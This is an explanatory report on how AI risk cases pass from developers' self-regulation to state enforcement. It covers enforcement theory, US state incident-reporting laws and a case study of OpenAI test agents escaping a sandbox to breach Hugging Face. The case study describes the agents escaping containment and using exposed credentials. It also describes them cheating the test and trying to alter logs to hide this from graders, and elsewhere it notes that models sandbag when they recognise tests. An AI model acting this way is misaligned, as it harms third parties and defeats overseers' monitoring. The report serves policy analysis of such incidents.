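# Gaps between self-regulation and state enforcement of AI risk

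## How a case passes from self-regulation to state enforcement

Companies that build advanced AI systems find and manage most of the risks from those systems themselves, and public authorities step in, at least in principle, when that is not enough. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the break-in. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) found it unclear whether the AI incident laws of California, New York or Illinois required OpenAI to report anything. By contrast, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law did cover the event.

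A *handoff* is the point at which responsibility for a risk passes from a private body to a public authority. (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) instead uses the word for the transfer of review and decisions from staff to AI agents inside a company.) A handoff's *trigger* is the event or finding that requires or allows it.

### Private rules, supervised rules and public force

Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets, monitors and applies to itself. For example, a gym writes its own rule against dropping weights, and its manager decides who has broken it and expels them. Under co-regulation, the industry still writes and applies the rules, but a public body supervises them. British television advertising works roughly this way. An industry committee writes the code, an industry-funded body handles complaints, and the public regulator, Ofcom, approves the code and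 can step in if the arrangement fails. State enforcement is action by a public authority that can compel, penalise or prohibit, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen. Scholars of regulation often arrange these approaches in an "enforcement pyramid", with self-regulation at the base.

AI is subject to both self-regulation and co-regulation. In September 2026 President Trump endorsed self-regulation when he asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor what they do, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). California attempted something closer to co-regulation in its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts companies to devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence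 behind them, and empowers public bodies to check the companies' claims. How far this counts as supervision depends on how those bodies check the claims, and the researchers acknowledge that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### The five steps of a handoff

A case that begins inside a company and ends with an order or a fine goes through five steps: detection, judgement against a threshold, transmission, receipt by an authority with jurisdiction, and action. It can stall at any step.

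Detection comes first, and in AI it usually falls to the developer, which holds the logs and often runs its most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them. Detection fails when nobody notices an incident, or when the victim notices before the company responsible does. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

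Next, somebody, normally the company, has to judge whether the event meets a *reporting threshold*, meaning how serious or certain a matter must be before it has to be reported. The company has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't. It may judge wrongly, or judge correctly against a threshold that is set in the wrong place. A further problem, which Arnold and Llerena point out, is that the American state laws make some reports depend on contested facts, such as whether a model deceived its developer. Often only an investigation could settle those facts, but the report was supposed to trigger that investigation.

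There is little evidence on how well such thresholds work. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) states that no earlier work had tested AI escalation criteria on real incidents. The paper proposes eight criteria and applies them to ten documented incidents, and to altered versions of those incidents, to find where the classifications fail. The sample is small, and it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it cannot show much about those that go undetected.

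The third step is sending the report to the state, which can go wrong if the report is late or contains too little. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's limit is 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official who read only those items about the Hugging Face break-in would not learn how hard the test environment was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice.

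People outside the company can also alert the government. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers letting outside evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report if a very serious finding stays unresolved. The government could then learn of the finding even if the company's management did not want to hear about it. But developers let evaluators in voluntarily, and may become less willing to do so once they know that findings could reach the government.

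In the fourth step, an authority with jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the matter, receives the report. A report may reach an office that lacks the power or expertise to use it, and where several offices share a field, each may assume that another has the case. The EU's AI Act divides the work from the start. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a central office handles general-purpose models, national authorities handle other AI systems within their borders, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

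The existence of a reporting channel also does not show that anyone reads the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades incident-reporting arrangements, separately assesses whether an official channel exists, whether any rule requires anyone to use it, whether institutions can formally refer incidents to one another, and whether officials have published records of incidents they received or handled. California has the channel and the requirement, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is due only from January 2027.

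In the last step, the authority should investigate, order a correction, impose a penalty, or close the file for a reason it can defend. It may instead do nothing, act too late, or discover that it has no power over what it has learned about. Sometimes it simply has too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

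A five-step process can lose many cases even when no single step looks especially bad. Suppose, for illustration, that each step works nine times in ten and that failures are independent. Then only about 59 percent (0.9⁵) of the cases that ought to reach action would reach it. This figure is not an estimate, because real failures are unlikely to be independent. A company that would rather not look for problems would probably also rather not report them.

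Some cases skip steps. A victim, journalist or employee can bring a matter directly to the state, and the California Governor's Office (2025) describes the new reporting channel as open to both companies and the public.

### A duty to report, a power to take over, a duty to act

When people ask after a failure why "the system" did not respond, they tend to combine three legal questions: what the company had to report, what an authority was allowed to do, and what the authority had to do. A duty to report binds the company. A *takeover power* lets an authority take a case out of private hands, for instance by ordering a product off the market, but does not oblige it to do so. A duty to act would bind the authority, and someone could hold it to account for failing to act.

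Under California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer "shall report" a *critical safety incident*. The state's emergency office "shall review" the developer's report, but only "may review" one from a member of the public. The office or the attorney general then "may transmit" the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The section doesn't require the office to act on the reported danger or authorize it to halt a model.

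The softer verb is reasonable, because an agency that had to act on every report would have to assign staff to trivial ones and would lose the freedom to put the worst cases first. But it also means that every party could comply fully with this section without any official responding to the risk.

The reverse also happens, where the state has the power to act but nobody had a clear duty to report. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and then served a subpoena (a legally binding demand for information). The doubt over whether OpenAI had to report the incident did not stop him, but it does affect how early the state finds out, and from whom.

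### Who can compel and who can only advise

The private side consists mainly of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though laws define the term differently. Each developer publishes a *safety framework*, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and CSIS counts twenty companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. The California Legislature has since required large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, though the company still decides most of its contents.

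California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, but under the state's *SB 53*, the attorney general, not the office, enforces the civil penalties.

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue them under laws much older than any AI statute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the case rests on the state's ban on unfair and unlawful business practices.

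The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers of the group over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office can begin by issuing its own order, whereas an attorney general who wants a company to change its conduct must generally persuade a court or negotiate a settlement. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), so its enforcement record is a few months long.

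The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can only advise. It is part of the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mission is to help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for national security risks. By June 2026, five developers had agreed to testing before release. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill that month to put the center into law, which implies that it had no statute of its own. The center has $10 million a year and, as of early November, no permanent head.

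The federal government can block access to AI models, but the body that tests them does not hold that power. CSIS records that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

The UK AI Security Institute is also an adviser. It studies and evaluates frontier models on a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, and Arnold and Llerena recommend it to US policymakers as a source of trusted expertise. Britain has no dedicated AI statute that would let the institute order a developer to hold back a model. The EU AI Office is the only one of these public bodies that can both examine a model and order a change to it.

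### Why finance, medicines and platforms are fair comparisons

In these three fields, as in AI, private parties usually see the danger first. An auditor sees a company's accounts, a drug wholesaler sees a pharmacy's orders and a platform sees a user's posts before any official does, and the state depends on some of them to report problems. These fields also have a longer history of failure, which has produced court rulings and official inquiries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53, similarly used adverse event reporting in medicine, transport and other fields as a model for AI. It argued that such systems can give regulation a starting point without necessarily placing new requirements on firms.

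The comparison has limits because financial and medicines regulators are mostly decades old and deal with harms that can be counted, such as missing money or overdose deaths, while much of the worry about frontier AI concerns events that have not happened. Banks also need a licence and medicines need approval before sale, whereas American developers release models without asking permission, and the federal testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. Platforms resemble AI more closely on all these points, and the two have begun to overlap. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under its platform law, the Digital Services Act, over sexualised images involving X's AI tool Grok.

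How useful the lessons from older fields are depends on why oversight of AI is weak. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers and the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI. Rost rated the FDA's accountability as strong. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, and it collects reports of harm after sale and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. But the ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show which of two explanations for the pattern is right. Frontier AI may have weak oversight because its institutions are new and voluntary, in which case the practices of banking and drug regulators should carry over reasonably well. Or the systems may be exceeding their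 overseers' ability to evaluate them, in which case even an agency as old and powerful as the FDA would struggle.

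## Whether the threat of state action makes self-regulation work

A company may keep its own safety rules because it takes the risk seriously or because it fears what the state will do if it breaks them. Regulators have long disagreed about which motive to rely on, with some believing that companies obey only under threat of tough sanctions and others that persuasion is usually enough. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that persuasion works best when the company knows harsher measures can follow, and uses the enforcement pyramid to show how.

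### The enforcement pyramid

In their example, an inspector who finds a violation first tries to persuade the company to fix it. If that fails, the inspector sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspended licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The inspector moves up the pyramid only while the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once it complies. Most cases should therefore end near the bottom, which is why the pyramid is widest there.

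A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The state first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules but the state approves them and can punish breaches. If that fails too, the state imposes ordinary government rules, first with discretion over punishment and then with automatic punishment. California's SB 53 roughly matches enforced self-regulation, except that the state doesn't approve the safety frameworks developers write.

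Ayres and Braithwaite had practical reasons for not starting with punishment. It is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. It can also backfire. Braithwaite had watched nursing home inspections and interviewed executives in industries such as coal and pharmaceuticals. He found that managers often agreed to costly changes when they faced almost no legal risk, because they thought the changes were right or because the law required them. Threats gave these managers a reason to resist. Others took advantage of a lenient inspector, so the leniency had to be conditional. The political scientist John Scholz had assumed that companies care only about costs, and he still reached the same conclusion, that regulators should cooperate first, retaliate when a company cheats, and forgive when it stops. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.

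The threat of state action may matter most for its effect on firms that the state never acts against. Chester Bowles, drawing on his work in American price control during the Second World War, concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

All of this assumes the regulator notices when a company stops cooperating. The regulator also needs sanctions of intermediate severity, and companies have to believe it will use them. Ayres and Braithwaite add that the two sides should expect to deal with each other again, because a profit-seeking company that faces the regulator only once will cheat while the regulator is still trying persuasion.

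Ayres and Braithwaite's own evidence for the effect of a severe top sanction was thin. A survey of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite helped conduct, found a group of agencies that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or stopping production on an oil rig. Ayres and Braithwaite called them "benign big guns", but acknowledged that they could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that had become lenient with its industry would also leave its powers unused.

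### Why a self-regulator may do just enough

The pyramid is advice to the regulator. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how a private self-regulator would respond to a government that might step in. The setting is finance, where the United States leaves some policing of brokers to bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange. In the model, brokers can cheat their customers. The self-regulator decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose, aiming to make its members as well off as possible.

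It therefore investigates less often than customers would want. Customers can believe an agent's promise only up to the amount the agent would rather pay than risk an investigation. If investigations are rare, no agent can credibly offer customers much more than its rivals do, so competition stops early and every agent keeps a larger share, an effect similar to that of a price-fixing agreement.

When the government can also investigate, a self-regulator that is too lax will prompt it to do so. The self-regulator therefore enforces more, but only enough that the government no longer finds it worthwhile to act. The threat of investigation thus raises the standard even though the government never investigates. The more investigations cost the government, the more laxity it tolerates, and the less the self-regulator has to enforce.

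The number of cases a regulator brings doesn't show whether the threat of state action is working. A regulator that brings no cases may have frightened the industry into policing itself, or the industry may not fear it at all.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment in which the model's predictions held, including that government oversight can largely offset the members' market power even when it is less efficient than private oversight. This supports the model's logic, but the experimenters set the payoffs, and a real government may be much worse at detecting how lax an industry has become. Van Koten notes that self-regulators in theoretical models also have an incentive to cover up violations they detect, and that their overall performance in practice has been mixed. The model also applies only partly to AI, because frontier developers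 mostly police themselves individually and many of the people an AI accident could hurt are not their customers.

### How large the threat has to be

The less likely the state is to detect laxity, the larger the sanction needed to deter it. As an illustration, suppose that laxity gains a firm 10, in any unit of money, and that the state detects it with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the firm keeps the gain even if caught, and cares only about the average outcome. The expected sanction is 0.05 times the sanction, so it exceeds the gain only if the sanction is above 200. In general, the sanction has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection.

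| Chance that the state notices | Sanction needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 1,000 |
| 0.05 | more than 200 |
| 0.10 | more than 100 |
| 0.25 | more than 40 |
| 0.50 | more than 20 |

Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself. Better detection may be easier, because courts and politicians resist very large fines and a company can only pay what it has.

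The firm's doubts about the regulator also raise the sanction needed to deter it. If the firm thinks the state has only a one-in-four chance of acting on laxity it notices, the probability of a sanction falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 and the necessary sanction rises from 200 to 800. Legal caps on fines also limit deterrence. With a detection probability of 0.05, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of a large company's worldwide turnover would deter only laxity worth less than 0.15 percent of turnover.

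Getting caught can harm a company's reputation as well as bring a fine, so these figures may be too high. Braithwaite and a colleague interviewed executives after corporate scandals and found that they cared deeply about their company's reputation, even where the publicity had done little financial damage. But a developer that expects to win a large market by releasing first has much more than 10 to gain.

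### Evidence from chemical plants and air pollution

The American chemical industry tested self-regulation with almost no threat behind it. Its main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no emissions targets. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside check, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

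In 2000, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with non-members, which was possible because federal law makes plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to any programme. The sample covered 3,606 plants from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than they predicted for its size and sector.

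Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Their yearly improvement relative to their sector was 0.045 lower, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members.

These numbers do not prove that joining made companies worse. It is safer to conclude that membership brought no visible improvement over staying out. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, although that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The models explained less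 than a tenth of the variation in improvement. Emissions across the whole industry also fell by nearly half, so companies were not doing nothing.

The threat of state action also did not vary in the study, since members and non-members faced the same federal regulators. For evidence on that threat, King and Lenox turned to the nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body had twice shown its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An earlier study had concluded that this self-regulator was highly successful. But nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition, which may explain part of that success.

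A defender of Responsible Care said the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

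Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, came closer to testing the threat itself. They studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and asked when a facility that had committed to regulate itself went on to improve its compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

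Ayres and Braithwaite had made a similar prediction, that self-regulation works better when regulators keep punishment in the background and let companies feel that they are acting responsibly. Another possible explanation is that companies that commit only after a regulator threatens them may mainly want to end the threat, and might have done little whether or not they were threatened. Regulators also choose whom to watch, so closely watched facilities probably differed from the rest in other ways. Short and Toffel can therefore show which circumstances accompanied real follow-through, but not what would happen if a regulator changed one of them at random. Their result on poor compliers casts doubt on any plan that relies on voluntary commitments to reform the worst companies, and they conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary deterrence.

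### Missing steps, empty threats and capture

Many regulators have no sanctions between a mild warning and a drastic penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The agency can use that power only for the most extraordinary offences, and the station knows this. The station can also gain from delay, because holding out may win concessions and at least postpones the cost of complying. They propose giving the agency more sanctions, so that it can penalise each further refusal.

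Until a legislature does so, an agency can improvise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers who investigated them and published the results. British water pollution inspectors, whose fines were tiny, emphasized the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as though prosecution was inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States. A well-funded AI developer would presumably challenge it.

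A regulator with a full set of sanctions can still fail to find violations. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, discuss a government department that used its staff and resources so inflexibly that it was less able to adjust its inspections. They observe that extensive research deals with how inspectors negotiate compliance once they are on site. Good advice about escalation does not help an agency find violations if it sends its inspectors to the wrong places.

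Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a more severe top sanction would let regulators resolve more cases by persuasion, provided milder steps were also available. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later narrowed that claim. It draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that adding a violent wing to a nonviolent movement made it less effective. The article concludes that the "benign big gun" fails as a general theory of social action. Armed struggle is very different from licensing and fines, so the finding weakens the general principle more than its use against companies.

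Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to answer because the pyramid helps to cause it. The repeated, friendly dealings that build cooperation also give a company time to win the regulator over. The usual remedies, such as rotating the regulator's staff or limiting their discretion, also damage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite propose including public interest groups as a third party that can object. They describe the case for this as purely theoretical. In AI, outside evaluators could play a similar part if developers give them access.

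### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

Frontier AI easily meets one of the pyramid's conditions, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator will deal with each of them repeatedly.

Detection is much weaker. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises because plants had to publish their emissions, and they said such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public record, and even California's individual incident reports are not public.

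The middle steps depend on the jurisdiction. The US federal government has little between voluntary testing and measures as severe as June's export control directive against Anthropic's models. The directive showed that the government was willing to use a drastic power, but it restricted who could use the models, so other developers could learn little from it about what would happen if they neglected their own safety rules. California's penalties fill part of the gap, and the EU AI Office's new powers fill more of it.

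Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes controls that tighten according to measured risk. The model is Basel III, the international banking standard under which banks must hold more capital as their risks grow. Mehta's scheme covers AI systems that developers use internally, and it scores each one in three ways:

- *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems.
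- *Cumulative red-team hours* counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model fail, weighted by their independence and access. A thousand hours from fully independent testers would count as 1,000 if they could examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they could only send it queries.
- The *alignment robustness score* measures how consistently the model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and in long tasks.

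A model that could do serious damage, has had little testing or behaves inconsistently would face stronger controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on the tools it can use, slower deployment or a mandatory audit. Separate working groups would hold response plans written in advance, and the most severe cases would go up to the US National Security Council.

Publishing the response formula beforehand should make it more believable, because the regulator will find it harder to back down. Mehta still gives a coordinator the final say over how much the controls tighten across the sector, so a developer could lobby for leniency. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the regulator escalates when a company behaves badly, whereas Mehta's controls would tighten even on a fully cooperative developer if its model became more capable. The developer could earn some relief by allowing more independent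 testing, which is a useful incentive, but it would lose part of the reward for good conduct that tit-for-tat depends on.

The scores could mislead, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and Mehta calls the access weights placeholders that still need calibration. A more serious problem is that the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta assigns it to two bodies in the US Commerce Department, the export control bureau and the federal testing centre, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to require AI incident reports or enforce anything. Until Congress gave them one, a developer that disliked a new restriction could presumably leave. Responsible Care had the same weakness, although under Mehta's plan outsiders would at least check the work.

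Any gradual approach also risks acting too late. A regulator playing tit-for-tat loses once to each cheat before it retaliates. That is tolerable in nursing home inspection, but the first serious failure of a frontier model might do the harm that regulation was meant to prevent. Mehta partly allows for this with a trigger that would tighten controls at once if a model crossed a preset dangerous-capability threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for companies that threats cannot deter is to take away their ability to do harm, usually by withdrawing a licence, but American AI developers are not licensed.

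## Which incidents must be reported: OpenAI, Hugging Face and US state law

American AI developers do not need a licence, so a state government that wants to act before a model does serious harm must learn of problems early, usually from the developer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report certain incidents. The Hugging Face break-in was the first difficult test of California's law, and state officials concluded that it fell below the reporting threshold.

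### The break-in and the warnings before it

The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published afterwards. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find a weakness in a piece of software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

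The agents kept working on the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents got out of the sandbox through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, partly with login credentials they had found exposed online. They downloaded four private code repositories, and went from initial access to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

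Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July.

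OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In May, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw both this and the message board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board and probing the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The package service crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and told the software's maker about one of them. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

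OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Most of this is OpenAI's own account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the models' behaviour. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, notes that their review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The review therefore can't show who at OpenAI knew what in May, which is what a regulator would most want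 to know.

### What the three state laws cover

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. California's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four categories:

- *Stolen or altered weights*: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
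- *Catastrophic harm*: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- *Loss of control*: the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- *Deception*: a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

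A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

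Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says that late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting the categories for weights and loss of control to cases of death or bodily injury. Under the earlier wording, the July incident could well have counted as a loss of control. Under the law as passed, a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft leads to no harm.

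The states differ more on when the reporting deadline starts. In New York, it runs from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

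| State and law | In force from | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A determination that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

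The other two states share California's 24-hour limit for reporting imminent dangers to life. These reports go to whichever police or safety agency is appropriate for the danger, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. New York's financial regulator may pass incident reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

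New York's wording could benefit a company that decides slowly, since the reporting period may not start until it has decided. Illinois's lower standard of certainty makes delay harder to justify. Neither law applied in July 2026, so only California could have required a report. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed testing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

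### Whether the deception category applied

The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so any duty to report had to come from the deception category. The main model's unreleased status made no difference, because California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations), and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

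Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived the company by getting round its restrictions and trying to pass the test with stolen answers. They also saw a more innocent explanation, that the agents had used every available means to solve the task. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

OpenAI's technical report has since supplied some of the missing evidence. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, and this aim was explicit in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that none of the attempts to alter records of the models' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also found little sign that the models were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated graders.

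There is a fairly good argument that these facts involve deception. An automated grader works on the developer's behalf, and a model can use deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring even if the attempt fails. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the tampering concealed cheating on a test, while the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, so the deception did not subvert the controls that failed.

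The California law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those *designed to elicit* the deceptive behaviour in question, and it applies only to the deception category. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and someone died, it would still have to report the incident. Two news outlets described the exclusion too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

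Arnold and Llerena therefore think the July incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking on assigned tasks in a controlled setting, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The opposite reading has some basis, because a hacking test more or less measures the ability to get round security, and OpenAI had removed safeguards to see how far the models could go. But the sandbox was meant to contain the test, and the agents were not supposed to attack it. The exclusion also fits poorly with the first notes on the message board, which came from a training run.

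Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for disaster somewhat, and an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. However, the statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control as forms a catastrophe could take, and the agents did both. OpenAI describes the episode as the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorization. It is far less clear how much the incident raised the risk of harm on the scale the statute describes, and the law gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

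California's officials disagreed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The office did not explain in either statement which part of the definition the hack failed to meet. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, including that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so he may have had less evidence of deception than is now public. The office's view matters because it receives the reports, but a court could disagree.

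### Four kinds of trigger

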